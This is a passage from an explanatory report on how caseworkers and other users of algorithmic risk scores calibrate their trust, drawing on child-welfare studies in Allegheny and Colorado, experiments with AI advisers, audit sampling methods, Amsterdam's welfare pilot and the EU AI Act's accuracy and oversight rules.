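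The results for scores that were too high fit the sceptical account better. A wrong zero raises a score only if the missing record would have lowered it, and few screeners knew which records lowered scores. An inflated score would therefore rarely have conflicted with the file. In the first analysis, staff treated overstated scores much like accurate ones, except at the top of the scale, where they investigated somewhat fewer of the overstated cases. In the later analysis, they investigated overstated cases slightly more often than accurately scored families with the same correct score. Staff therefore compensated much more clearly for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high.

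But screeners could produce this imbalance by following a simple rule, without recognising any errors. Suppose a screener investigates whenever either the score or the file worries her. She will investigate when the score is too low but the file is alarming, which looks like correcting the tool, and when the score is too high but the file is reassuring, which looks like falling for its mistake. This would be a sensible rule for someone who cannot tell which source to believe, because missing a child in danger is much worse than investigating unnecessarily.

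That can't be the whole explanation, since staff did dismiss some families with wrongly high scores. Some apparent failures may not have been failures. When staff investigated families whose scores were wrongly high, the families received services or had a case reopened about as often as comparable families with accurate scores. Staff may have had reasons for concern that the recalculated score didn't reflect.

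In other settings the imbalance has gone the other way. The later version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* describes a study of sentencing in Maryland, where officials had miscalculated some recommended sentences. For violent offences, judges became more lenient when the recommendation was mistakenly low, but tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high. Sele and Chugunova (2022), in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, found that people used algorithmic recommendations more when they could adjust them, but that their adjustments lowered the quality of the final decisions.

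The Allegheny results therefore support a modest version of the favourable account, in which staff often compensated when a score omitted history they could see. That fault came from bad data, so it is poor evidence of how staff respond to plausible errors. To learn whether staff can recognise a properly calculated score that is wrong about a family, researchers need to know what happened to the children.

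### What each kind of mistake costs

An error that staff miss matters according to what it does to someone. In child welfare, the result depends both on whether the score is right and on what the user does with it:

| Score and situation | User follows the score | User overrides the score |
|---|---|---|
| High score, child is safe | Needless investigation (over-reliance) | Family left alone |
| Low score, child is in danger | Danger missed (over-reliance) | Danger investigated |
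| High score, child is in danger | Danger investigated | Danger missed (under-reliance) |
| Low score, child is safe | Family left alone | Needless investigation (under-reliance) |

Relying too much or too little on scores can lead workers either to miss a danger or to investigate a family needlessly. A missed danger may mean continued abuse or, in the worst cases, a child's death. A needless investigation is less harmful, but *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes it as possibly traumatic and as a step towards separating a child from the family.

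The same pattern applies to suspects. A judge who follows a mistaken high score or ignores a correct low one may detain someone who would have come to court and committed no crime. If the judge follows a mistaken low score or ignores a correct high one, the harm falls on a later victim or on the court. An agency cannot tell which of these people are being harmed if it knows only how often its staff override the tool.

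Selective reliance means following the tool when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Perfect selective reliance would avoid every harm in the table, but partial selective reliance can protect some people much better than others. Suppose a tool gives low scores to 100 children in danger and high scores to 100 safe families, and staff catch 60 of the wrong low scores but only 15 of the wrong high ones. They miss 40 children in danger and needlessly investigate 85 families. If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a needless investigation, the 40 children still account for most of the harm. It may then be reasonable for staff to concentrate on scores that look too low, even though this choice harms the 85 families.

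### Racial gaps with and without the screeners

These harms may also affect some groups more than others. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues compared the decisions Allegheny's staff made between August 2016 and May 2018 with those the tool would have made alone. They assumed that the tool would investigate every referral with a correct score of 15 or more, which would have produced about as many investigations as the staff carried out. They left out referrals where staff had no discretion. The percentages below are shares of all Black or all white children in the data.

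| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone would investigate | 71% | 51% |
| Staff using the tool investigated | 62% | 53% |
| Tool would investigate, staff dismissed | 22.3% | 17.6% |
| Tool would dismiss, staff investigated | 13.1% | 19.5% |

The gap between Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points under the tool alone, but it was nine with staff using the tool. (The paper gives 29.5% as the last figure in the table, but its counts imply 19.5%.) A cut-off of 15 produces one of the tool's largest gaps, but the staff's gap was smaller than the tool's at every cut-off from 10 to 20.

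Staff disagreed with the tool about more than a third of the children in each group, in both directions. In interviews, some said they consciously took into account racial bias in who gets reported, while others said they did not consider race. Several thought the tool gave too much weight to contact with public services, which is more common among Black families.

The smaller gap does not show that the staff's overrides were right or that they corrected a biased tool. A screener who followed the tool in a random 45% of cases and gave every family in the remaining cases the same chance of investigation would also reduce a gap of 20 points to nine, without knowing anything about any family. Equal investigation rates also do not guarantee equal treatment if the children in one group face more danger, as Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues acknowledge.

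The tool may not have changed the gap much. Before it was introduced, the gap was about 11 points. The later version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, which counts referrals rather than children, reports a gap of nine points both before and after. It also finds that staff responded to the score similarly for both groups. The simplest explanation is that staff kept using information other than the score, and that this information produced a smaller gap than the tool would have.

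### Outcomes that depend on the decision

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues also compared the accuracy of the tool alone with that of staff using it. They counted an investigation as correct if a court removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a dismissal as correct if neither happened. By this measure, the tool would have been right for 51.0% of children, and staff were right for 46.5%.

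The measure behind these figures counts as wrong any investigation that does not end in removal or a quick new report. Staff look bad on it, since tossing a coin for each child would score 50%. But as long as most children experience neither outcome, a county could beat both the tool and its staff by dismissing every referral. Staff also told the researchers that they were looking for immediate danger, such as an empty fridge or a parent on drugs, and were not trying to forecast what a court would do in two years.

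The decision also affects the outcome used to judge it. If staff investigated a child whom the tool would have dismissed, the investigation made removal more likely, and a removal counts as a success for the staff and an error for the tool. If staff dismissed a child whom the tool would have investigated, the dismissal made removal less likely, which again favours the staff. New reports may favour the tool instead, because a worried teacher has more reason to call again if nobody visited the family. The two distortions need not cancel out, so the difference of 4.5 points could be too large or too small.

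The evidence from the software fault has a related weakness, a form of the selective labels problem. The agency decides whether to offer a family services only after investigating it. If staff investigated 60 of 100 families whose scores were too low, and 33 of those 60 received services, that would support the decision to investigate the 60. It would not show whether the other 40 were safe.

Researchers need an outcome that is recorded for every child, investigated or not, and does not depend on the agency's own judgement. Hospital visits come closer to this than court orders or new reports do.

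### A trial with hospital records

Grimon and Mills used hospital records in their Colorado trial, which ran from November 2020 to March 2022. The software randomly assigned each household to one of two groups the first time it came up, and the household stayed in that group if someone reported it again. The teams deciding whether to investigate could see the tool's score for one group and held their usual discussion without it for the other. The trial covered 4,681 children, and the teams recorded a score in at least 73% of the decisions where they had access to one.

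The researchers then counted six kinds of hospital visits associated with maltreatment, such as visits for injuries, self-harm or exposure to drugs, and combined them into an index of harm. They left out the first 30 days because an investigator might send a child to a doctor. In the table, the p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if access to the tool had no effect.

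| Outcome | Without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury visits per child | 0.17 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Urgent visits per child | 0.54 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Index of harm | Average set to 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Children in the worst 1% on the index | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |

This is encouraging, but less certain than the percentages make it look. Visits of all six kinds fell, but none of the six declines was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers chose the six outcomes before the trial, but had not yet decided to combine them this way or to focus on the worst 1%. When they counted visits of any of the six kinds, the fall was 13% (p = 0.10). Hospital records also miss harm that never leads to a hospital visit, and they include accidents that no social worker could have prevented.

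The teams achieved this by choosing different children at a given level of risk, not by following the score. They investigated about 30% of children with or without the tool, and access to it did not shift their investigations towards high-scoring children. Among children whom the teams dismissed, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the group with the tool (p between 0.05 and 0.10). Since the agency had not investigated these children, the difference suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who could safely be left alone. Investigators also found an existing injury on about 11% of the children they visited in the group with the tool, compared with 6% in the other group.

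The results for the highest scores are the most relevant to overrides. When teams without the tool dismissed children who would have scored 20, the children later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average. When teams could see the 20 and still dismissed the child, later harm was only 0.1 standard deviations above the average. The difference is imprecise (p = 0.070), but it is better evidence for the favourable account than anything from the Allegheny fault, because these scores did not come from a software error and the teams still seem to have picked out high-scoring children who were in less danger.

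### How a score might help without being followed

Grimon and Mills propose that the score freed up the teams' attention. The tool summarizes in one number the family history that a team would otherwise have to piece together from old records. The team can then spend more effort on information the score leaves out, such as the new allegation and whether the family's circumstances have changed.

The teams' written notes offer some support. With the tool, notes were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to use time-related words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". The benefits for children were also concentrated in difficult cases. Harm fell when the notes expressed uncertainty, the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes, or the child had recently been in hospital, and hardly changed otherwise.

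The changes in wording were small, however, and the researchers chose the word groups with this explanation in mind. They also cannot rule out that seeing any number, high or low, reminded teams to think about a family's past. Seeing a score does seem to have mattered. In 11% of the cases assigned to the tool, teams tried to look up the score but found it temporarily unavailable, and those children fared about the same as children in the group without the tool.

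The same mechanism might help explain why Allegheny's staff investigated more high-risk families even when the fault had hidden the flag. If using the tool taught them to look harder at family history, they could have benefited from it even while disregarding a particular score. Nobody has tested this in Allegheny.

Access to the tool may have reduced racial disparities too. Among children with below-average scores, teams without the tool investigated Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children, while teams with the tool investigated both groups at similar rates. But the trial included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared. The gaps in later harm between advantaged and disadvantaged children also shrank by about half or more, though these reductions could be due to chance. An earlier draft reported strong statistical evidence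 for these reductions, but the researchers withdrew that claim after finding an error in how their software ran the test.

Grimon and Mills tested whether the teams would have done even better by deferring more to the score. They compared teams using the tool with a hypothetical rule that investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Where the rule and the teams without the tool made the same decision, they used the child's actual outcome. Where the rule would have dismissed a child whom the team had investigated, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off, which favours the rule. Where it would have investigated a child whom the team had dismissed, they tried a range of possible benefits from investigation. For realistic values, teams using the tool did slightly better than this generous estimate of the rule, though the difference was within the margin of error.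 So there is no sign that the teams relied on the scores much too little, even though they barely followed them.

In a second trial, by contrast, decisions did move in the direction of the scores. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where a supervisor could see the score next to the usual case records. Access to the score increased foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the rest. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

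The fall in later reports is harder to interpret than a fall in hospital visits, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a neighbour might have reported. The placements themselves could have caused some of the fall. Even so, the two trials together make it hard to argue that staff who never learn whether their scores were right must use them badly.

### Why a useful tool does not prove calibrated trust

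A trial of this kind compares decisions made with and without a tool, but does not measure what users believe about the tool. A tool can improve decisions even when its users follow much of its bad advice and reject much of its good advice.

Suppose a fraud officer working alone would judge 70 of 100 claims correctly. Her new tool judges 75 correctly, including 20 of the 30 that she would get wrong, but it misjudges 15 of the 70 that she would get right. She switches to the tool's answer in 12 of the 20 cases where it would correct her and in 5 of the 15 where it would mislead her. She therefore makes 77 correct decisions, more than either she or the tool would make alone. A randomised trial would correctly show that the tool helps her, but it would not show that she accepted 5 bad recommendations and rejected 8 good ones.

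If the attention explanation is right, the Colorado results are even less informative about trust. One team might believe a score of 20 meant near-certain danger, and another might think the number was almost meaningless. Both could respond by asking who had custody and what had changed since the last report, and both could make better decisions as a result. An agreement rate would not reveal the tool's influence either, because the teams investigated high-scoring children no more often than before.

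Allegheny's fault accidentally tested its staff's calibration by giving them faulty scores about real children, which no agency could ethically do on purpose. In more than three-quarters of the referrals in the later analysis, the displayed score differed from the recalculated one, usually only slightly. Staff seem to have compensated for many of the larger errors case by case, but the fault lasted for more than a year. The researchers think that staff might have detected it if the tool had displayed the records behind each score, though staff might also have trusted the display and stopped checking the originals.

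A screener with calibrated trust would have relied on the tool less while it was miscalculating scores and more after the county repaired it. Researchers could check whether screeners did so by comparing how closely they followed the displayed scores before and after the repair, while allowing for other changes at the hotline. The finding that staff often compensated for a wrong score does not show whether their trust was calibrated, because a screener can doubt a particular score without learning that the tool has been miscalculating scores for months.

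## What feedback adds and what can replace it

Allegheny's staff used a faulty tool for more than a year without learning how its forecasts had turned out. To find out whether they would have trusted it less with that feedback, researchers need to compare two groups that use the same tool, only one of which learns the results. Jones and colleagues made this comparison using students and a chatbot instead of screeners and a risk score.

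### Advisers with good and bad records

The students first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers then picked five of these questions for each student to discuss with an AI adviser before answering again. The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, a helpful adviser always argued for the right answer and an unhelpful one for the wrong answer. On the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the student, and the researchers counted how often students adopted its answer.

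In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they felt unsure about, helpful advisers persuaded 95% of students, advisers that had been right half the time persuaded 80%, and unhelpful ones persuaded 61%. The second experiment repeated this with 128 students who never learned the answers. The same three types of adviser persuaded 90%, 88% and 89%, respectively, so the adviser's record made no detectable difference.

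The first two experiments ran at different times. In the third, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. Half the students had conversations, and the rest saw a one-line hint that gave the recommended answer without any argument. The fifth question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always recommended a wrong answer.

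| | Persuaded by an adviser with a helpful record | Persuaded by an adviser with an unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

The ten-point gap in the second row could easily be due to chance. Of these conditions, the hints are most like a risk score, because both come without an argument. Students followed the hints less often than they followed a conversational adviser, but in both cases the record hardly mattered unless students learned the answers.

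Every figure in the table is an error rate, because the adviser was wrong on the fifth question. Students who had learned that their conversational adviser was reliable were misled more often than students who had learned nothing about it (67% against 38%). They had good reason to listen, since it had just been right four times out of four. But they had learned from the feedback only how far to trust the adviser in general, which did not help them notice its one wrong answer. An officer who learns that her tool is usually right will probably follow more of its mistakes too, but may still make better decisions overall.

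Students without feedback could partly tell the adviser's correct answers from its wrong ones. In conversations about the first four questions, when they and the adviser disagreed, they accepted 81% of its correct answers and 48% of its wrong ones. Yet on the fifth question they treated an adviser that had been wrong four times much like one that had been right four times. Allegheny's staff may have done the same with their faulty scores. Students who saw only hints could not tell correct answers from wrong ones, accepting 25% of the correct ones and 32% of the wrong ones. A screener has more information than they did, because she can compare a bare score with the file.

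These experiments differ considerably from casework. The participants were psychology students answering quiz questions with undisputed answers, which they learned within minutes. They had only five trials, and most of the advisers were either always right or always wrong. A tool that is right in 70% of cases would make four errors in a row less than 1% of the time, so users of real tools would seldom get such clear evidence so quickly. A fourth experiment used GPT-5 and American adults recruited online, all of whom received feedback. The AI adviser persuaded 90% of people when it had a perfect record and 55% when it had been right half the time, which suggests that the effect of a record is not limited to students or to advisers that are always wrong. Still, a user would need about 80 outcomes to estimate an accuracy of around 70% to within ten percentage points.

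### When outcomes change little

People who learn whether a system was right do not always change their opinion of it. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each completed 30 tasks involving grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. For each task, participants saw an AI system's answer, chose whether to use it and learned whether it was correct. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the system was to be right in future. The rating did not change after 67.3% of the outcomes.

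How much should it have changed? Suppose a user expects a tool to be right 70% of the time and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen ten cases. The rules of probability then give

new belief = (10 × 0.70 + successes) / (10 + successes + failures)

One success should raise her estimate from 70% to 73%, and one failure should lower it to 64%. A person who thinks in round numbers might reasonably leave the rating at 70 after a success. But small changes add up, and after five successes and five failures she should be at 60%. Participants who never changed a rating began an average of about 30 percentage points from the system's real accuracy and were just as far away at the end. The others began at a similar distance and finished 21 points away.

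When people changed their ratings, the change was about as large as it should be under a formula of this kind. Across all ratings, including unchanged ones, the average response was only half as large. Biswas and colleagues caution against concluding that people either learn perfectly or not at all, because looking only at the ratings that changed makes the response seem stronger. An unchanged rating may also hide a small change of mind.

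They distinguish feedback that fails to change a belief from feedback that changes the belief but not the user's later decisions. An agency might address the first problem with a running total of the tool's results, which is harder to dismiss than one more outcome. For the second, staff would need to know what to do differently. An officer may accept that the tool is poor at assessing self-employed claimants and keep following it because nobody has told her what to use instead. The reanalysis provides little evidence of how common this is, since it examined reliance only descriptively.

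Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) measured decisions more directly in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* In two experiments, 800 and 711 online participants estimated the chance that speed-dating couples would want a second date. They made each estimate alone, then revised it after seeing an AI system's prediction. Some participants learned the actual outcome after each couple.

This feedback increased the weight participants gave to the system's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. It improved their accuracy by only about half as much in the first experiment, and by too little to distinguish from chance in the second. The system was more accurate than most participants, so relying on it more was generally sensible. But when participants followed its advice and did worse as a result, they gave it less weight on the next couple, even though one bad outcome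 gave them little information about that couple.

Fogliato and colleagues found that feedback lowered reliance on their model. This is compatible with the finding that feedback can raise reliance, because learning the outcomes should make people rely more on a tool that does better than they expected and less on one that does worse.

Single outcomes are especially hard to learn from when the tool forecasts a probability. Suppose a tool gives certain families a 30% risk of court-ordered removal, and a screener wonders whether the true risk is only 15%. A removal is modest evidence for the 30% figure, since it is twice as likely at that risk. If the family stays together, she learns even less, because this would happen 70% of the time at a 30% risk and 85% of the time at a 15% risk. She would learn far more from a summary of what happened to 400 families with that score. An agency that cannot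 send each screener the results of her own cases may therefore be able to give her a more useful summary, provided it can find out the results itself.

### Accuracy figures

For users, the easiest substitute for feedback is a published accuracy figure. Lu and Yin found that one such figure was enough to stop people from judging a model by how often it agreed with them. Producing a good figure takes more work, because someone has to collect outcomes, including those of cases the agency dismissed, and do so again as the tool and the population change.

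A tool's overall accuracy can mislead even when it is reported correctly. If 5% of claims are fraudulent, a tool that never flags any is 95% accurate but catches no fraud. If a quarter of people have short records, a tool that is right 80% of the time overall might be right for 90% of people with long records and only 50% of those with short ones. An officer who knows only the overall figure has no reason to trust the score less when a person's record is short.

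A more useful figure for a screener would be the share of families with a given score who later experienced the predicted outcome, shown with the date and the number of families behind it. But screeners may not use such figures even when they are displayed. The Douglas County teams had percentages on their screens and discussed only the score from 1 to 20.

### Opening low-scoring files at random

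An accuracy figure cannot include misses that nobody has looked for. The most direct solution to this selective labels problem is to investigate a random sample of the unopened files. The fraud office in the first section, which opened 200 files and left 800 unopened, would investigate some of the 800 as thoroughly as it did the 200.

The number of files needed depends on the expected rate of fraud among them, *p*, and the acceptable margin of error, *e*. At 95% confidence, the usual approximation is

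*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

If the office expects to find fraud in 5% of low-scoring files and wants to know the rate to within two percentage points, it needs 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 460 checks. Halving the margin quadruples the work:

| Expected rate among low-scoring files | Margin of error | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 points | 203 |
| 5% | 2 points | 457 |
| 5% | 1 point | 1,825 |
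| 2% | 1 point | 753 |
| 30% | 5 points | 323 |

If 5% of the 800 unflagged files were fraudulent, the tool would have missed 40 frauds. The office found 60 frauds in the 200 flagged files it opened, so the tool would be missing 40% of all the fraud. It would still be useful, because fraud would occur in 30% of the flagged files and 10% of the whole pool. Opening flagged files would therefore find fraud three times as often as opening files at random.

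The office could spread the 460 checks over ten batches of claims, with 46 in each. If it can open only 200 files per batch, it has to leave 46 flagged files unopened. Of the 150 lowest-scoring flagged files, 35 (23%) were fraudulent. At that rate, the office would miss about 11 frauds per batch and find two or three by random checking, a net loss of about eight. It might lose fewer if it skipped the flagged files with the lowest scores.

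A much smaller sample is enough for a rougher check. The first section considered the possibility that 30% of the unopened files were fraudulent, which would make the tool worthless. If that were true, a random sample of 30 files would contain three or fewer frauds less than 1% of the time. An office that found only one fraud in such a sample could rule out this possibility, although it still wouldn't know whether the miss rate was 2% or 8%.

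Random checks are harder to justify in child welfare. If 5% of low-scoring referrals involved real danger, 460 investigations would help about 23 children and subject about 437 families to an inquiry that found nothing. A call to the child's school would be less intrusive but would miss more dangerous cases. If calls detected only 60% of these cases, a true rate of 5% would appear to be 3%.

Staff can also distort the estimate by putting less effort into files they expect to be harmless. A supervisor could prevent this by mixing the random files with flagged ones and hiding the scores until the investigation is over. Officers would then see some outcomes for files they normally never see. But if ten officers share a batch of 46 random files, each sees only four or five, so the office would have to pool the results and report them to everyone.

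### Other people's records and second opinions

An agency can also look for outcomes that other institutions have already recorded. Grimon and Mills did this in Colorado by comparing children's hospital visits in cases that teams had decided with a score and in cases they had decided without one. An agency could routinely produce similar figures, for example by reporting each year how many children whose cases it dismissed later went to hospital with injuries, broken down by score.

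Linking records this way intrudes less on families than new investigations do, but it requires legal agreements, secure handling of medical data and reliable matching of names. If a fifth of the relevant visits are recorded under a name or address that doesn't match, a true rate of 5% will be measured as 4%. The error could be larger for families who move often, and the tool may also perform badly for them.

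Court records show the removals that Allegheny's tool predicts, so they are better evidence of how accurately it predicts but worse evidence of whether children were in danger. Both kinds of record arrive late, and the agency may have revised the tool by then.

An independent expert could review a dismissed referral the following week and judge whether the child seemed to be in danger. That judgment addresses the screener's question more closely than a later court order does. At half an hour per file, reviewing 460 files would take 230 hours, or about six working weeks for one person. The reviewer should not see the score or the screener's decision, because either could influence the reviewer's judgment.

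Expert reviewers can be wrong, so the agency should not treat their judgments as outcomes. Suppose reviewers are right in 85% of files and the tool in 75%, with independent errors. They will agree in 0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 67.5% of files, so an agency that treats the reviewers as infallible will underestimate the tool's accuracy. If the reviewers and the tool make enough of the same mistakes, perhaps because both depend on the same incomplete records, the agency will overestimate it.

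A second reviewer can help with the first problem. Two such reviewers would agree with each other in 74.5% of files if their errors were independent. Using that figure and the formula for agreement from the earlier section, the agency could work out that each reviewer is right 85% of the time, and then that the tool is right 75% of the time. This fails if the reviewers make the same mistakes, so the second should preferably come from a different office. Even with more reviewers, the agency can't detect a danger that left no trace in the file.

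### Practice on closed cases

Agencies can recreate outcome feedback in training. A new screener might read 50 closed cases, judge each one, see the tool's score and then learn what happened. She would learn how often she and the tool were each right, and get some practice in recognising cases where she should override the tool. Chen and colleagues found that participants did better with similar past cases than with lists of factors, which gives some reason to think this training would help.

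The choice of training cases matters because a course built from an agency's archives will contain few families whose cases were dismissed, and trainers may prefer instructive examples, which tend to be the ones the tool got wrong.

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested training of this kind. It asked 234 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from a system that was right 80% of the time. After everyone had judged ten reviews, about three-quarters of the participants used eight more to practise finding the system's faults. They said whether its advice was correct, adjusted the words it had highlighted as evidence and immediately learned what they had missed. All the participants then judged another ten reviews.

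Participants' accuracy fell from 67% before practice to 63% afterwards, although they could have scored 80% by always following the system. When they disagreed with the system, they switched to its answer in 28% of cases, down from 34%. They switched from a wrong answer to correct advice in 30% of cases, down from 38% (relative AI reliance), and kept a correct answer against wrong advice in 61%, down from 64% (relative self-reliance). These last two rates would add up to 100% if participants switched at random. They added up to 102% before practice and 91% afterwards, so there is no sign that participants learned which advice to reject.

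Of these changes, only the drop in accuracy was statistically significant. Fatigue could account for some of it, since the session took 51 minutes on average. But the practice cases were also misleading. To encourage a critical attitude, He and colleagues had made the system wrong on four of the eight. Participants already underrated the system, guessing on average that it was right about 58% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a participant who held that view as firmly as if she had seen ten cases, and who assumed the practice cases were representative, should have lowered her estimate to 54%, even further below the system's true accuracy.

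A trainer could avoid this by choosing cases at random or by telling trainees that the course contains an unusual number of errors. Trainees would learn the tool's overall accuracy from random cases but might see few examples of any particular fault. A course could use a random set to teach how often the tool is wrong and a separate set to show what its errors look like.

### Warnings about a tool's limits

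If the developers know where the tool fails, telling users takes even less effort. In the skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues, participants received one of five introductions to the system. One contained no examples, while others showed predictions the system was confident about, unconfident about, or both. The fullest version also showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction.

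People who received that warning rated individual predictions somewhat differently from people who saw no examples, and by some measures the two groups also differed in how closely their ratings matched the system's performance. They did not differ reliably from people who saw examples without the warning. It made no difference whether the examples showed confident or unconfident predictions. On average, the choice of introduction explained only about 3% of the variation in how far people's ratings were from the system's performance.

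This may be because participants could not apply the warning. A participant who knows that blurring can change a prediction still doesn't know which of the 15 predictions she sees would have changed. General warnings seem to be even weaker. Jones and colleagues warned all their students that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically, yet in the second experiment the unhelpful adviser persuaded 89% of students when they got no feedback.

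A warning is more useful if the user can recognise the cases it covers. Suppose a tool lacks records from outside the state, so it is right in 85% of cases where the family has always lived there but only 35% where the family has recently arrived. Recent arrivals make up 10% of cases, so the tool is right 80% of the time overall. A caseworker is right in 60% of both kinds of case. If she is warned about recent arrivals, she can use her own judgement for them and follow the tool otherwise, which would make her right 82.5% of the time. If she hears only that the tool "has limitations" and overrules it in a random 30% of cases, she will be right 74% of the time, less often than if she had always followed the tool.

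### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam took many of the recommended precautions with Smart Check, a tool for screening social assistance applications. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, it used 15 items of data to identify applications that might need further investigation, which a city employee then carried out. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports says the city corrected the model after early tests showed ethnic bias, brought in academics and consultants, and chose an explainable algorithm over more opaque ones. The city also consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project. The Pulitzer Center reports that Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, believed promising early results had vindicated the city's approach.

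Lighthouse Reports found that when the city tried Smart Check on real applications, the tool was still biased and no more effective than human caseworkers. Before that trial, an employee deciding whether to trust the tool could have pointed to bias tests, outside experts and an explainable design. These were sensible precautions, but they didn't include a record of how the tool performed on new applications.

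A pilot supplies that record before staff come to depend on the tool. It can also avoid part of the selective labels problem. Suppose the tool and the caseworkers each choose 100 applications from the same pool, and investigators who don't know who chose which find errors in 30 from each set. The two are then equally good at choosing. The city can make that comparison without knowing how many errors remain in the rest of the pool, but it would need that number to say how much both of them miss.

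Some agencies have done far less testing. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* records that Rotterdam had never run code to check whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and that the French social security agency CNAF had never audited its model for bias. Without those checks, neither employer could have told its staff whether its model was biased.

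### What the EU's AI Act will require

European law will soon make some of this information compulsory. The AI Act classes many systems as high-risk, including many that authorities use in law enforcement or to decide who receives public benefits. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and their instructions for use to state the level of accuracy and how the provider measured it. *Recital 74*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, also urges providers to give this information to deployers, the organisations that use the systems, in a clear and easily understandable way.

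The Act's rules on human oversight require a provider to design a high-risk system so that the people who supervise its output can understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, and disregard or override its recommendations.

These duties do not apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as policing and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the amendment postponed the Annex III rules by 16 months but left the human oversight obligations unchanged.

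A declared accuracy figure may do little to help caseworkers if it appears only in a manual that technical staff alone read. The provider may also have measured accuracy on cases where another agency's decisions had affected the outcomes. An agency could comply with both sets of rules and still never tell its caseworkers how last year's low-scoring cases turned out.

Europe also has no common standard yet for measuring accuracy. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that would support the rules on high-risk systems. By October 2026, they had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.
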